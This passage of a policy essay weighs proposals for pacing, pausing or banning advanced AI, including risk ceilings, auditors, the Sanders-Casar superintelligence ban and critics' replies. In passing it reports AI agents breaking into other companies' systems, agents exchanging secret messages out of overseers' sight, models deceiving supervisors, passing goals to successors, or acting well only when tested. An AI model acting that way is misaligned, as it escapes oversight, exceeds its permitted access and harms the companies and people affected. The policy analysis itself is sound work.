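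Auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research. They could read a sample of what the models were doing, but many cases would be unclear, such as when a model fixes a bug in software that both researchers and customers use. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from the limits. If companies abused the exemptions, it would drop them, or allow newer models to do safety research only within a published safety share.

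A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that it would be hard to say when training ends, because companies train a model in several stages and often keep updating it after release. If the nine months began after pretraining, a company could spend them improving the model with reinforcement learning and then use a much stronger model on the first day allowed. If every update restarted the count, a company couldn't fix a flaw in a model without losing the use of it for another nine months. Regulators could instead wait to restart the count until small gains had added up, as with a shorter waiting period, but then they would have to measure capability after all.

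The starting date of the wait would matter more if training runs were long. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that on this trend runs would reach nine months around 2027. Epoch thinks runs longer than that would make little economic sense. With a nine-month run and a nine-month wait, a model could start helping with research 18 months after its training began. A company might then argue that a half-trained version from the middle of the run was a finished model whose nine-month wait had already started.

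The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned. A company could train several new models while its researchers worked with an old one, and nobody would learn how the new ones behaved as researchers until they became eligible. The AI Futures Project expects nearly the opposite effect, because companies would probably release models to the public before using them internally, and customers would then find many of the faults first. This is a good answer for released models, but the rule doesn't require companies to release any, and customers' everyday tasks, such as writing emails, would reveal little about whether a model would sabotage its successor. Early release would also let foreign companies use an American model for AI research months before its maker could.

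### A ceiling on assessed risk

Compute and age are only rough guides to danger, so in August the AI Futures Project considered a direct limit on risk the ideal design, if a government could run it competently. Several outside organizations would each estimate the probability that a company's activities over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a set limit.

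The group illustrates the limit with assumed numbers. A takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in takeover. The ceiling reduces this to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies at the frontier for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴, which must equal 0.6 for the total risk to be 40 percent. So *r* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54), or about 0.9 percent per company per month.

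The AI Futures Project gives the figure as "roughly 1%", a fair rounding, since a risk of exactly 1 percent per company-month adds up to about 42 percent over 54 company-months. It adds in footnotes that it is hard to say when a takeover has become irreversible. If assessors waited for a billion deaths, governments might already have lost the power to respond. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's data centers, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

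The limit would probably have to be stricter than 1 percent, because 18 months is the length of an unrestricted takeoff and pacing is meant to lengthen it. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, there would be 90 company-months, and the limit would have to be below 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. With a fourth company, the limit would also have to be stricter. Four companies at 0.9 percent a month each would bring the total over 18 months to about 49 percent, even if all four obeyed the rule.

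For comparison, the group cites the Federal Aviation Administration, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the group's figure of 1 percent a month is roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit for each hour, even though a plane crash doesn't threaten everyone on Earth. The group calls its own figure "enormously high" but thinks companies might still find it extremely difficult to meet.

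Assessors would also have to make very fine distinctions. An unrestricted race with a 75 percent risk over the same 54 company-months would carry a risk of about 2.5 percent per company-month, compared with 0.9 percent for the regulated race. Engineers can estimate small probabilities for aircraft because they have test data and records of millions of flights, but no such records exist for AI takeovers. METR's published assessment of AI companies, which the group cites as a forerunner, contains no numerical estimates of risk.

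If assessors could measure risk, a risk ceiling would reward companies for developing AI more safely. Companies could meet it together by agreeing to use AI methods that were ten times less efficient but safer. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a limit on compute would only slow the company down. Companies could also move faster whenever they had strong evidence of safety.

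Because the ceiling depends on judgment, it would be easy to abuse. Companies would press the assessors to accept optimistic estimates, and a government could use pessimistic ones to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove an assessor was biased. A compute limit applies to every company equally, and an official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch. Another reader of the group's blog would prefer compulsory liability insurance. An insurer has its own money at stake, which should make it careful about break-ins like the one in July, but it couldn't pay out after human extinction.

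By November the group had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026), which argues against a policy closely related to the group's own ideal. Under this policy, a company would have to halt development if auditors found its safety case, an argument that a model won't cause harm or escape control, unconvincing. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He thinks auditors under pressure to let progress continue would probably approve such models anyway, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval."

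The objection about braking applies less to the August ceiling, because assessors would review all of a company's plans, including its security against theft, and not only whether to deploy a finished model. The objection about knowledge applies fully, because asking experts for a percentage won't help much if they can't tell whether a model is safe. A government that wanted to act soon would do better with compute shares or an age limit, because whether a company has broken those rules is at least a question of fact.

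### IFP's if-then rule

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and some of them think it would be better to start pacing now. Under IFP's proposal, the government and the companies would first specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Pacing would begin only when AI crossed one of these thresholds.

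The government would then encourage companies to move chips and staff away from the dangerous activity. Some would go to wider use of existing AI, including new applications in fields such as biology, and the rest to making automated research safer or helping society withstand its effects. Money and chips would go to much the same uses as under the compute shares, but IFP gives no percentages. It stresses that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

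IFP lists some possible thresholds as illustrations. One is a certain rate of improvement in reasoning ability from one model to the next. Others include an AI finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, someone using an AI to design and make an effective biological weapon below a certain cost, and a misaligned model causing a certain amount of harm.

People with very different forecasts could agree on this approach in advance, because someone who thinks AI will never reach a threshold can accept the rule without expecting it to take effect. But several of the thresholds would give little warning. Moving chips to safety research would come late if it began only after AI had helped someone make a biological weapon or a misaligned model had done serious damage. A threshold based on how fast models improve would give earlier warning, but it would work only if outsiders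 could test models that a company hadn't released.

Waiting for agreement that AI has crossed a threshold is risky too. The AI Futures Project fears that by the time everyone accepts that Automated Coder has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. Agreeing on a definition can also take years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), four years after the US Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Crossing one of IFP's thresholds would only lead officials to consider moving resources, so neither a company nor its rivals could know beforehand what the company would have to do.

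### Auditors whose access can be withdrawn

All but the simplest of these rules depend on people who can see inside AI companies. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that the main existing example, METR's access to Anthropic, is voluntary. A company can cooperate while the findings do it no harm, then restrict access once an audit could stop a training run. One reader said that companies that took part in METR's risk report could remove findings and withdraw. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of access and can arrive unannounced.

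The AI Futures Project does assume that the government would require access, so the criticism is really that it doesn't explain how. A law could settle this by giving auditors a right to enter and penalizing companies that withhold records. Whether officials could demand this without a new law is a separate legal question. Until Congress acts, the group recommends choosing auditors in advance, negotiating their access and testing the rules on a small scale, starting with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent. It also suggests having AI do some of the inspecting, since an auditor can erase an AI's memory after it reads a company's secrets.

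Legal access wouldn't help much without enough auditors to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology found this weakness in a proposed framework that would require companies to submit new models to CAISI, the government's testing center, before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the company could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so how well the requirement worked would depend on the agency's staff and tools. A limit on research speed would need even more of both, because auditors would have to follow thousands of jobs every day instead of testing a few finished models a year.

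## The view that advanced AI should be paused and superintelligence banned

The best-known call for AI companies to stop came before the proposals to pace them. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't quickly agree. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reprints a passage in which they asked whether people should develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They thought unelected tech leaders should not make that decision.

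No major laboratory stopped, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) collects later statements by company leaders. In December 2025 Musk said he would slow AI down if he could. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. These statements don't commit the speakers to anything until their conditions are met. But they suggest that a voluntary pause was never likely to work, even among people who took the danger seriously, and later campaigners have asked for a law.

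### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it safely and keep it under control. It would not affect existing AI. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, which set a minimum duration and named a model that companies shouldn't surpass, the Statement gives no dates and names no model.

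*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who rarely appear together, including Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Others include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the pope's adviser on AI, Prince Harry, and the AI pioneers Hinton and Bengio. The list is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence isn't confined to one party or profession, but weaker evidence that the signatories agree about policy. Their reasons range from extinction to lost jobs and the erosion of human dignity, and they could sign the one-sentence statement without choosing among them.

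The Statement sets no numerical threshold for either condition for lifting the prohibition, and it doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public is in favor. Both conditions must be met, so the prohibition would remain if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe but most people still didn't want it. Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description covers the condition about science but omits the one about public support.

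### Why stop instead of slowing down

Sanders argues that pacing AI development is not enough. When you are racing toward a cliff, he said, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes."

The argument for a pause and a ban starts from how developers control AI now, which is by judging what a model does and training it to do more of what they approve of. This requires people, or AI systems they trust, to recognize bad behavior. A system much smarter than its supervisors could produce work that they can't judge, and it might behave well in tests because it detected that it was being tested. Nobody has shown a method of control that would still work then. Engineers learn from their failures with most technologies, but if they failed to control a superintelligence, they might not get another chance. Slowing down helps only if researchers find a method in the extra time. Someone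 who has no idea how long that will take has reason to make further development depend on finding the method instead of on a schedule.

Supporters cite the July incident as evidence that companies are already losing control of their AI. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, during which its agents sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, including one that read "We should obey collective." Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems. These incidents show that companies sometimes fail to supervise today's models, though not that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. To make their case, supporters of a ban need only show that nobody yet knows how to control one, and few AI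 researchers would dispute that.

The rest of the case is about consent. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute complains that AI developers have never asked humanity "if this is OK." People may risk their own lives, but they generally may not impose a risk of death on strangers for profit, and the strangers here include everyone alive. Consent can't mean that each person has a veto, because then nobody could build anything, and a patient who might die waiting for a cure could veto the pause. A more reasonable version is that public institutions should decide instead of companies. That supports a vote in Congress, but a vote to go ahead would also satisfy it. Supporters therefore need evidence that the public would vote no, and the polls provide only some.

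### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and published its text on September 23. The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. That is a low limit for 2026. A cluster of 100,000 chips, smaller than the one OpenAI used for a single 2026 model, would reach it in about three days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is also lower than the one in the 2023 letter. The pause would therefore stop even new models far below the frontier. It wouldn't stop all progress, because training methods keep improving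 and companies would have a strong incentive to get more out of models just under the limit.

The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, much as a bank needs one to take deposits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it publicly. The requirement to submit plans would also cover models that a company never releases.

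The ban has no end date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or circumvent the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" (forced dissolution) for companies that do. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The act would also make it US policy to seek agreements with other countries, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

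The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Inspectors could do this only if they found the system while it was still under control, but the sponsors fear that a superintelligence could resist them. Inspectors would also have to find every copy, since a company may store a model's files in several places. The department's duty to find dangerous abilities early seems much more useful.

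The sponsors argue that the bill holds companies to their own promises. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each promised to stop developing their technology if it went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The companies kept the right to decide when that point had come, but the bill would make that decision for them now. Casar defends this by saying that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

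The bill is unlikely to pass soon. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress. The incoming Democratic majorities improve its chance of a hearing more than its chance of becoming law, because President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A British bill against superintelligence, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI, is no closer to passing. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

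### Which systems would count as superintelligence

A ban with prison terms needs a definition that people can apply, but the sponsors have described theirs in several ways. The summary they released on September 3 includes any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses "superintelligence" only for systems that far surpass people.

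The difference matters because GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president thinks may be AGI, came out on the day the summary appeared. If it is AGI, the summary's definition would have made it a crime to develop a model already on sale. Even GPT-4 is a borderline case. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam and did well on many other academic and professional tests. A prosecutor could argue that these tests cover a broad range of tasks, while a defense lawyer could answer that passing the bar exam isn't the same as practicing law. The summary also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the standard, so a company might be liable for changes other people could make to its model.

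According to Stan, the text published on September 23 requires a superintelligence to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is a clear improvement, because a model that only equaled people would no longer count. But whether a model beats people at "most" tasks depends on which tasks are listed. Suppose a model beats people at 90 percent of short tasks, such as translating a page, and at 10 percent of long projects, such as running a clinical trial. If the list has 60 short tasks and 40 long projects, the model beats people at 58 of the 100 and counts as a superintelligence, but with 40 short tasks and 60 long projects, it beats them at only 42 and doesn't count.

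The result also depends on which people the model has to beat. The average adult can't program or read Latin, so a current chatbot might already beat that person at most written tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence has a much higher standard, which Hardin explains as AI that can outperform *all* humans at most cognitive tasks. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses an even stricter definition, in which a system must exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off, a definition that doesn't compare AI with people's abilities.

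| Source of the definition | What a system must do | Would GPT-6 Astra count? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Probably not |
| Sponsors' summary, September 3 | Match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks | Arguably yes |
| Bill text, September 23 | Beat humans in most domains or tasks | Depends on which humans and which tasks |
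| Casar's interview | Escape people's ability to control it or turn it off | Probably not |

Casar's definition is closest to what people fear, but a company would learn that its system met it only when it tried to turn the system off and failed. Like Sanders's own description, his definition would also allow a superhuman system that obeyed its owner, which many signatories of the Statement would still oppose.

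An alternative test in the bill covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This sensibly includes a specialized system that could design a catastrophic virus but do little else. The test is hard to apply because nobody can safely check whether a system has this ability. It is also unclear what counts as one system, since a group of agents like the one in the July incident might be able to do things that no single agent could. The September 3 summary broadened the test further by including the ability to "undermine" the US government, which could describe a program that writes convincing disinformation.

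Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. If these traits are prohibited, many existing models could be banned, since models have already deceived their supervisors. If they are only warning signs, someone has to decide at what point a system that shows them breaks the law.

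The central difficulty in writing such a law is defining superintelligence. A definition broad enough to stop it before somebody builds it will probably also cover products that people already use, while a narrower one may apply only after it exists. Congress could reduce the problem by adding requirements to the definition. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, requires both superhuman performance and the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to Congress Docket. That would exclude a superhuman chatbot that only answered questions, but companies could turn such a chatbot into an agent with fairly little work.

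The new department, with its board of expert advisers, would presumably decide the hard cases. If the ban took effect before the department existed, prosecutors and juries would have to decide them, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what is forbidden. Because companies would have to submit plans, the department could rule on each system before training began, and a company that followed an approved plan would not face prison for misjudging what the law forbids. Officials would still have to predict what a model would be able to do, which its own developers often can't. The pause is much easier to enforce than the ban, because whether a company has used 10²⁵ operations is a question of fact.

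### A pause with no clear end

The pause has a different weakness, which is that nobody can say how long it would last. Creating an agency takes time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. The Department of Homeland Security opened within about three months of the law that established it, but mainly by absorbing 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could take over CAISI's small staff, but it would have to hire most of its experts from the companies whose work it had just stopped.

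The conditions for ending the pause also give a lot of power to whoever staffs the department. Government agencies almost always have vacancies, so an administration that liked the pause could prolong it for years by never declaring the department "fully staffed". Senators could do the same by refusing to confirm its leaders. An administration that disliked the pause could end it early by hiring quickly and publishing weak rules. The length of the pause would not depend in any of these cases on whether researchers had learned to control more capable AI, which was the reason for the pause.

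A fixed end date would make the pause more predictable, but companies might wait for it and then resume where they left off. It would be better to require Congress to vote every six or twelve months on whether to continue the pause, after hearing from the department about what researchers had learned. This would also address some people's fear that a temporary measure will become permanent through neglect.

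Any later Congress could repeal the ban, but the ban doesn't state what would justify repeal. If it included the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, vague as they are, researchers would at least know what they had to show.

### Stopping construction instead

In March, Sanders had proposed another way to slow AI. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would immediately stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws to ensure that AI was safe, that workers shared in the gains, and that data centers didn't raise electricity prices or harm communities or the environment.

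This bill avoids the problem of defining superintelligence because it regulates buildings. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* explains that it would cover facilities used for AI at scale. It would also cover any site that exceeds 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses advanced liquid cooling. If each GPU needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 20 megawatts can power roughly 14,000. Inspectors can check numbers like these without knowing what a model can do, and a company can't easily hide a building site.

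However, limiting construction is a poor way to limit AI capability. Companies could continue to train models in the data centers they already have, and could move chips from serving customers to research, so the most dangerous work might be the last to slow down. The moratorium would also restrict a data center that only ran chatbots for hospitals as much as one that trained frontier models. It would slow AI mainly in later years, when companies would otherwise have had many more chips, whereas the September bill would stop the training of large new models on the day it became law.

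The moratorium would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable protections for safety, workers and the environment. Few countries have such laws, so the ban might nearly end American exports of AI chips. The sponsors want the export ban partly to keep companies from moving construction overseas. Residents who oppose data centers because of noise or electricity bills may still prefer the March bill, because the September bill would do little for them.

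### Lost benefits, and the supporters' replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the September bill as soon as its sponsors announced it. The foundation's president, Daniel Castro, argued in a statement from ITIF (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He thinks these benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that safety research should continue alongside development. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) had recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead of a ban.

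Castro compares benefits from AI that people already have with risks from AI that nobody has built. A ban on superintelligence would not take away existing benefits if its definition excluded existing models, and the benefits it would take away are as speculative as the dangers. His objection is stronger against the pause, which would stop useful new models along with dangerous ones, and would be stronger still if the ban turned out to cover products already on sale. Part of ITIF's case has also become weaker since December 2025, when it called AI systems "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to.

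Supporters reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about "medical breakthroughs". Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders who signed the Statement, wants companies to work as fast as they can on tools that cure diseases. AlphaFold, a specialized model that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024, and training it took less than a hundredth of the operations that the pause would allow. But general models have since become useful for science too, and GPT-6 Astra set records on tests in biology and medicine. If general models turn out to be the best at medical research, giving up more capable ones means losing some cures.

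Castro also argues that a ban would give an advantage to China, which would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that American and Chinese leaders could do the same for AI. The example shows that bitter rivals can agree on limits, but Reagan didn't remove American missiles from Europe before he had the treaty, whereas the bill would stop American companies first and seek agreements afterward.

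Some people who worry about superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking the danger seriously. But he didn't endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal on AI.

The bill has supporters inside the companies it would restrict. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." He accepts that the benefits might be enormous, so Castro's list of benefits wouldn't change his mind. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks the present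 path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

Their support carries some weight because they know the technology and because the law could dissolve their employers. But there are only a few of them, and many more AI company employees signed the July letter, which didn't include a call for anyone to stop. Scholz said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That is closer to the Statement's prohibition, which scientists and the public could eventually lift, than to the bill's permanent one.

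## The view that no new restriction is needed

President Trump, his technology adviser David Sacks, and many investors oppose both slowing and stopping AI development. Some academics who don't share Trump's politics reach similar conclusions. Their reasons differ, so an answer to one often doesn't address the others. For example, an international agreement that included China might win over someone who opposes a slowdown because China wouldn't join, but someone who distrusts government might dislike that option most.

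### Losing the lead to China

Trump gave his main reason in Doonbeg, Ireland, on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei first called for pacing. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he told a reporter that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins." He granted that some regulation was necessary but named none, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" and thought that winning would itself help with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails," as long as the country kept its lead.

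The argument is strongest if a short lead can bring a lasting advantage. Suppose one country gets AI that can find flaws in every major operating system six months before its rival does. It could repair its own computers and break into the rival's, and the rival might never fully recover. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so it might only change which country gets such AI first.

"Whoever wins AI wins" holds only if the winner controls what it has built. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, doubts this because he thinks developers are building minds without understanding what those minds want. If he is right, a country could finish first and still be harmed by its own AI. That argument won't persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that Trump used that word for fears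 of an AI catastrophe in posts that week.

The China argument is also stronger against some policies than others. A pause with no clear end could use up any American lead, while a 60-day waiting period would delay American companies much less because their research would continue during it. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how large the lead is, but Trump has objected to both policies in the same terms.

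Trump's later remarks are hard to reconcile with one another. On September 24, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence (his name for AI) "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. The leaders then agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. In a speech at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of frontier models and called AI "almost completely good", but said people had to be "very careful" with its bad elements (ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026)).

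The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting gives little further detail, according to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

The strategic argument is against restraint by one side, so it gives no reason to refuse joint guardrails that China also keeps, even if such guardrails don't fit the word "hoax". Its supporters can also accept stronger protection against theft, as well as security testing that doesn't delay a release.

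### Whether companies could slow down by themselves

Sacks co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI adviser until March. He answered Amodei and Altman by telling them to go ahead and slow down. They run the frontier companies, he wrote, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to "agree not to build it."

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants the two companies to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. Sacks thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them. He also questioned whether METR, the evaluator that works with Anthropic, is independent.

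His suspicion of Anthropic predates the pacing debate. In July he objected to calling Chinese open models tainted by intellectual property theft. American companies build on these models, including the coding company Cursor, which trained its own system on top of China's Kimi K2.5. He argued that the label would scare developers away from the models and benefit Anthropic, which "doesn't want to have the competition" (ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)).

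The companies reply that whoever slows down alone loses ground to the others. Sacks's advice that they "agree" might solve this, since only a few companies would have to join, but competitors who agree to limit their products may be breaking antitrust law. About a week after his post, four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the supposed agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Whatever the suit's merits, Sacks can't easily tell the companies to agree while denying them legal protection for doing so.

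He could mean that each company should decide for itself, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. But few companies would stop for a year while everyone else continued, which is a reason to have a common rule.

That doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture, that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A rule can be necessary and still enrich the companies that asked for it. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named after two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted to sell liquor while the legal shops were closed. The bootleggers profited however sincere the Baptists were, and a single AI company might be in both positions, sincerely believing a rule is needed and also profiting from it.

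A rule's details are a better guide than anyone's motives to whether it protects incumbents. If complying costs $50 million a year regardless of a company's size, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, while one with $500 million spends 10 percent. Amodei's outline mostly avoids this problem by covering only companies at or near the frontier.

Sacks's word "cartel" suggests that a law limiting how fast AI companies can improve could weaken competition, even if nobody intended that. The companies spend enormous sums trying to overtake one another. Under such a law, they could all spend less and keep their existing customers. A challenger with a better method would face the same limit and lose its best chance of catching up. Consumers would get slower improvement and perhaps higher prices.

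Congress could reduce these gains by having independent experts set the limits and by barring companies from exchanging commercial information. It could also keep companies liable for the harm they cause, as Amodei's November outline does, which would remove one of Sacks's September objections. If Congress appointed the evaluators itself, that would address his doubts about METR, though he doesn't want an approval process either. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but he also worries about capture and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't write the rules. The capture argument is therefore a poor reason to have no law, though it is a good reason to distrust a company's draft.

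### What liability and voluntary promises can do

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. The European Union will strengthen it on December 9, 2026, when software will start to count as a product under its strict liability rules. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Liability costs a careful company little and doesn't require officials to predict which models are dangerous.

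Liability works best for harm that is fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the responsible company to pay for. Harm to a patient from a chatbot's dangerous advice may qualify. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits less well because the European rules compensate individuals, not companies. Hugging Face would have to rely on other law.

Very large harms are a bigger problem. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though spending up to $100 billion could be worthwhile for society. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but not for human extinction.

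People who share Sacks's view also accept voluntary standards. On September 29, the day Trump ordered agencies to rename AI, technology executives signed an accord at the White House that *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The agreement is supposed to be "morally binding", a phrase that led even the conservative Patriot Post to ask whether self-policing would be enough (*Will 'Self-Policing' Be Sufficient for 'Super Intelligence'?*, 2026). Such an accord can spread practices that companies can adopt with little sacrifice, such as sharing information about attacks. It is least reliable when a company would lose its place at the frontier by keeping a promise, which is when a promise to slow down would matter.

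### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-developed case against emergency restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

People who hold this view distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. Adoption is usually slowest because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors. Hospitals and other institutions where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI even more slowly because they need evidence that a system is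 reliable and often a regulator's approval. If adoption is this slow, society has time to notice problems and correct them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without perfecting its goals. Companies can restrict what a system may access, monitor it and shut it off, as they already do with other software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that badly misunderstands instructions to fail at minor tasks first, so few organizations would trust it with important ones.

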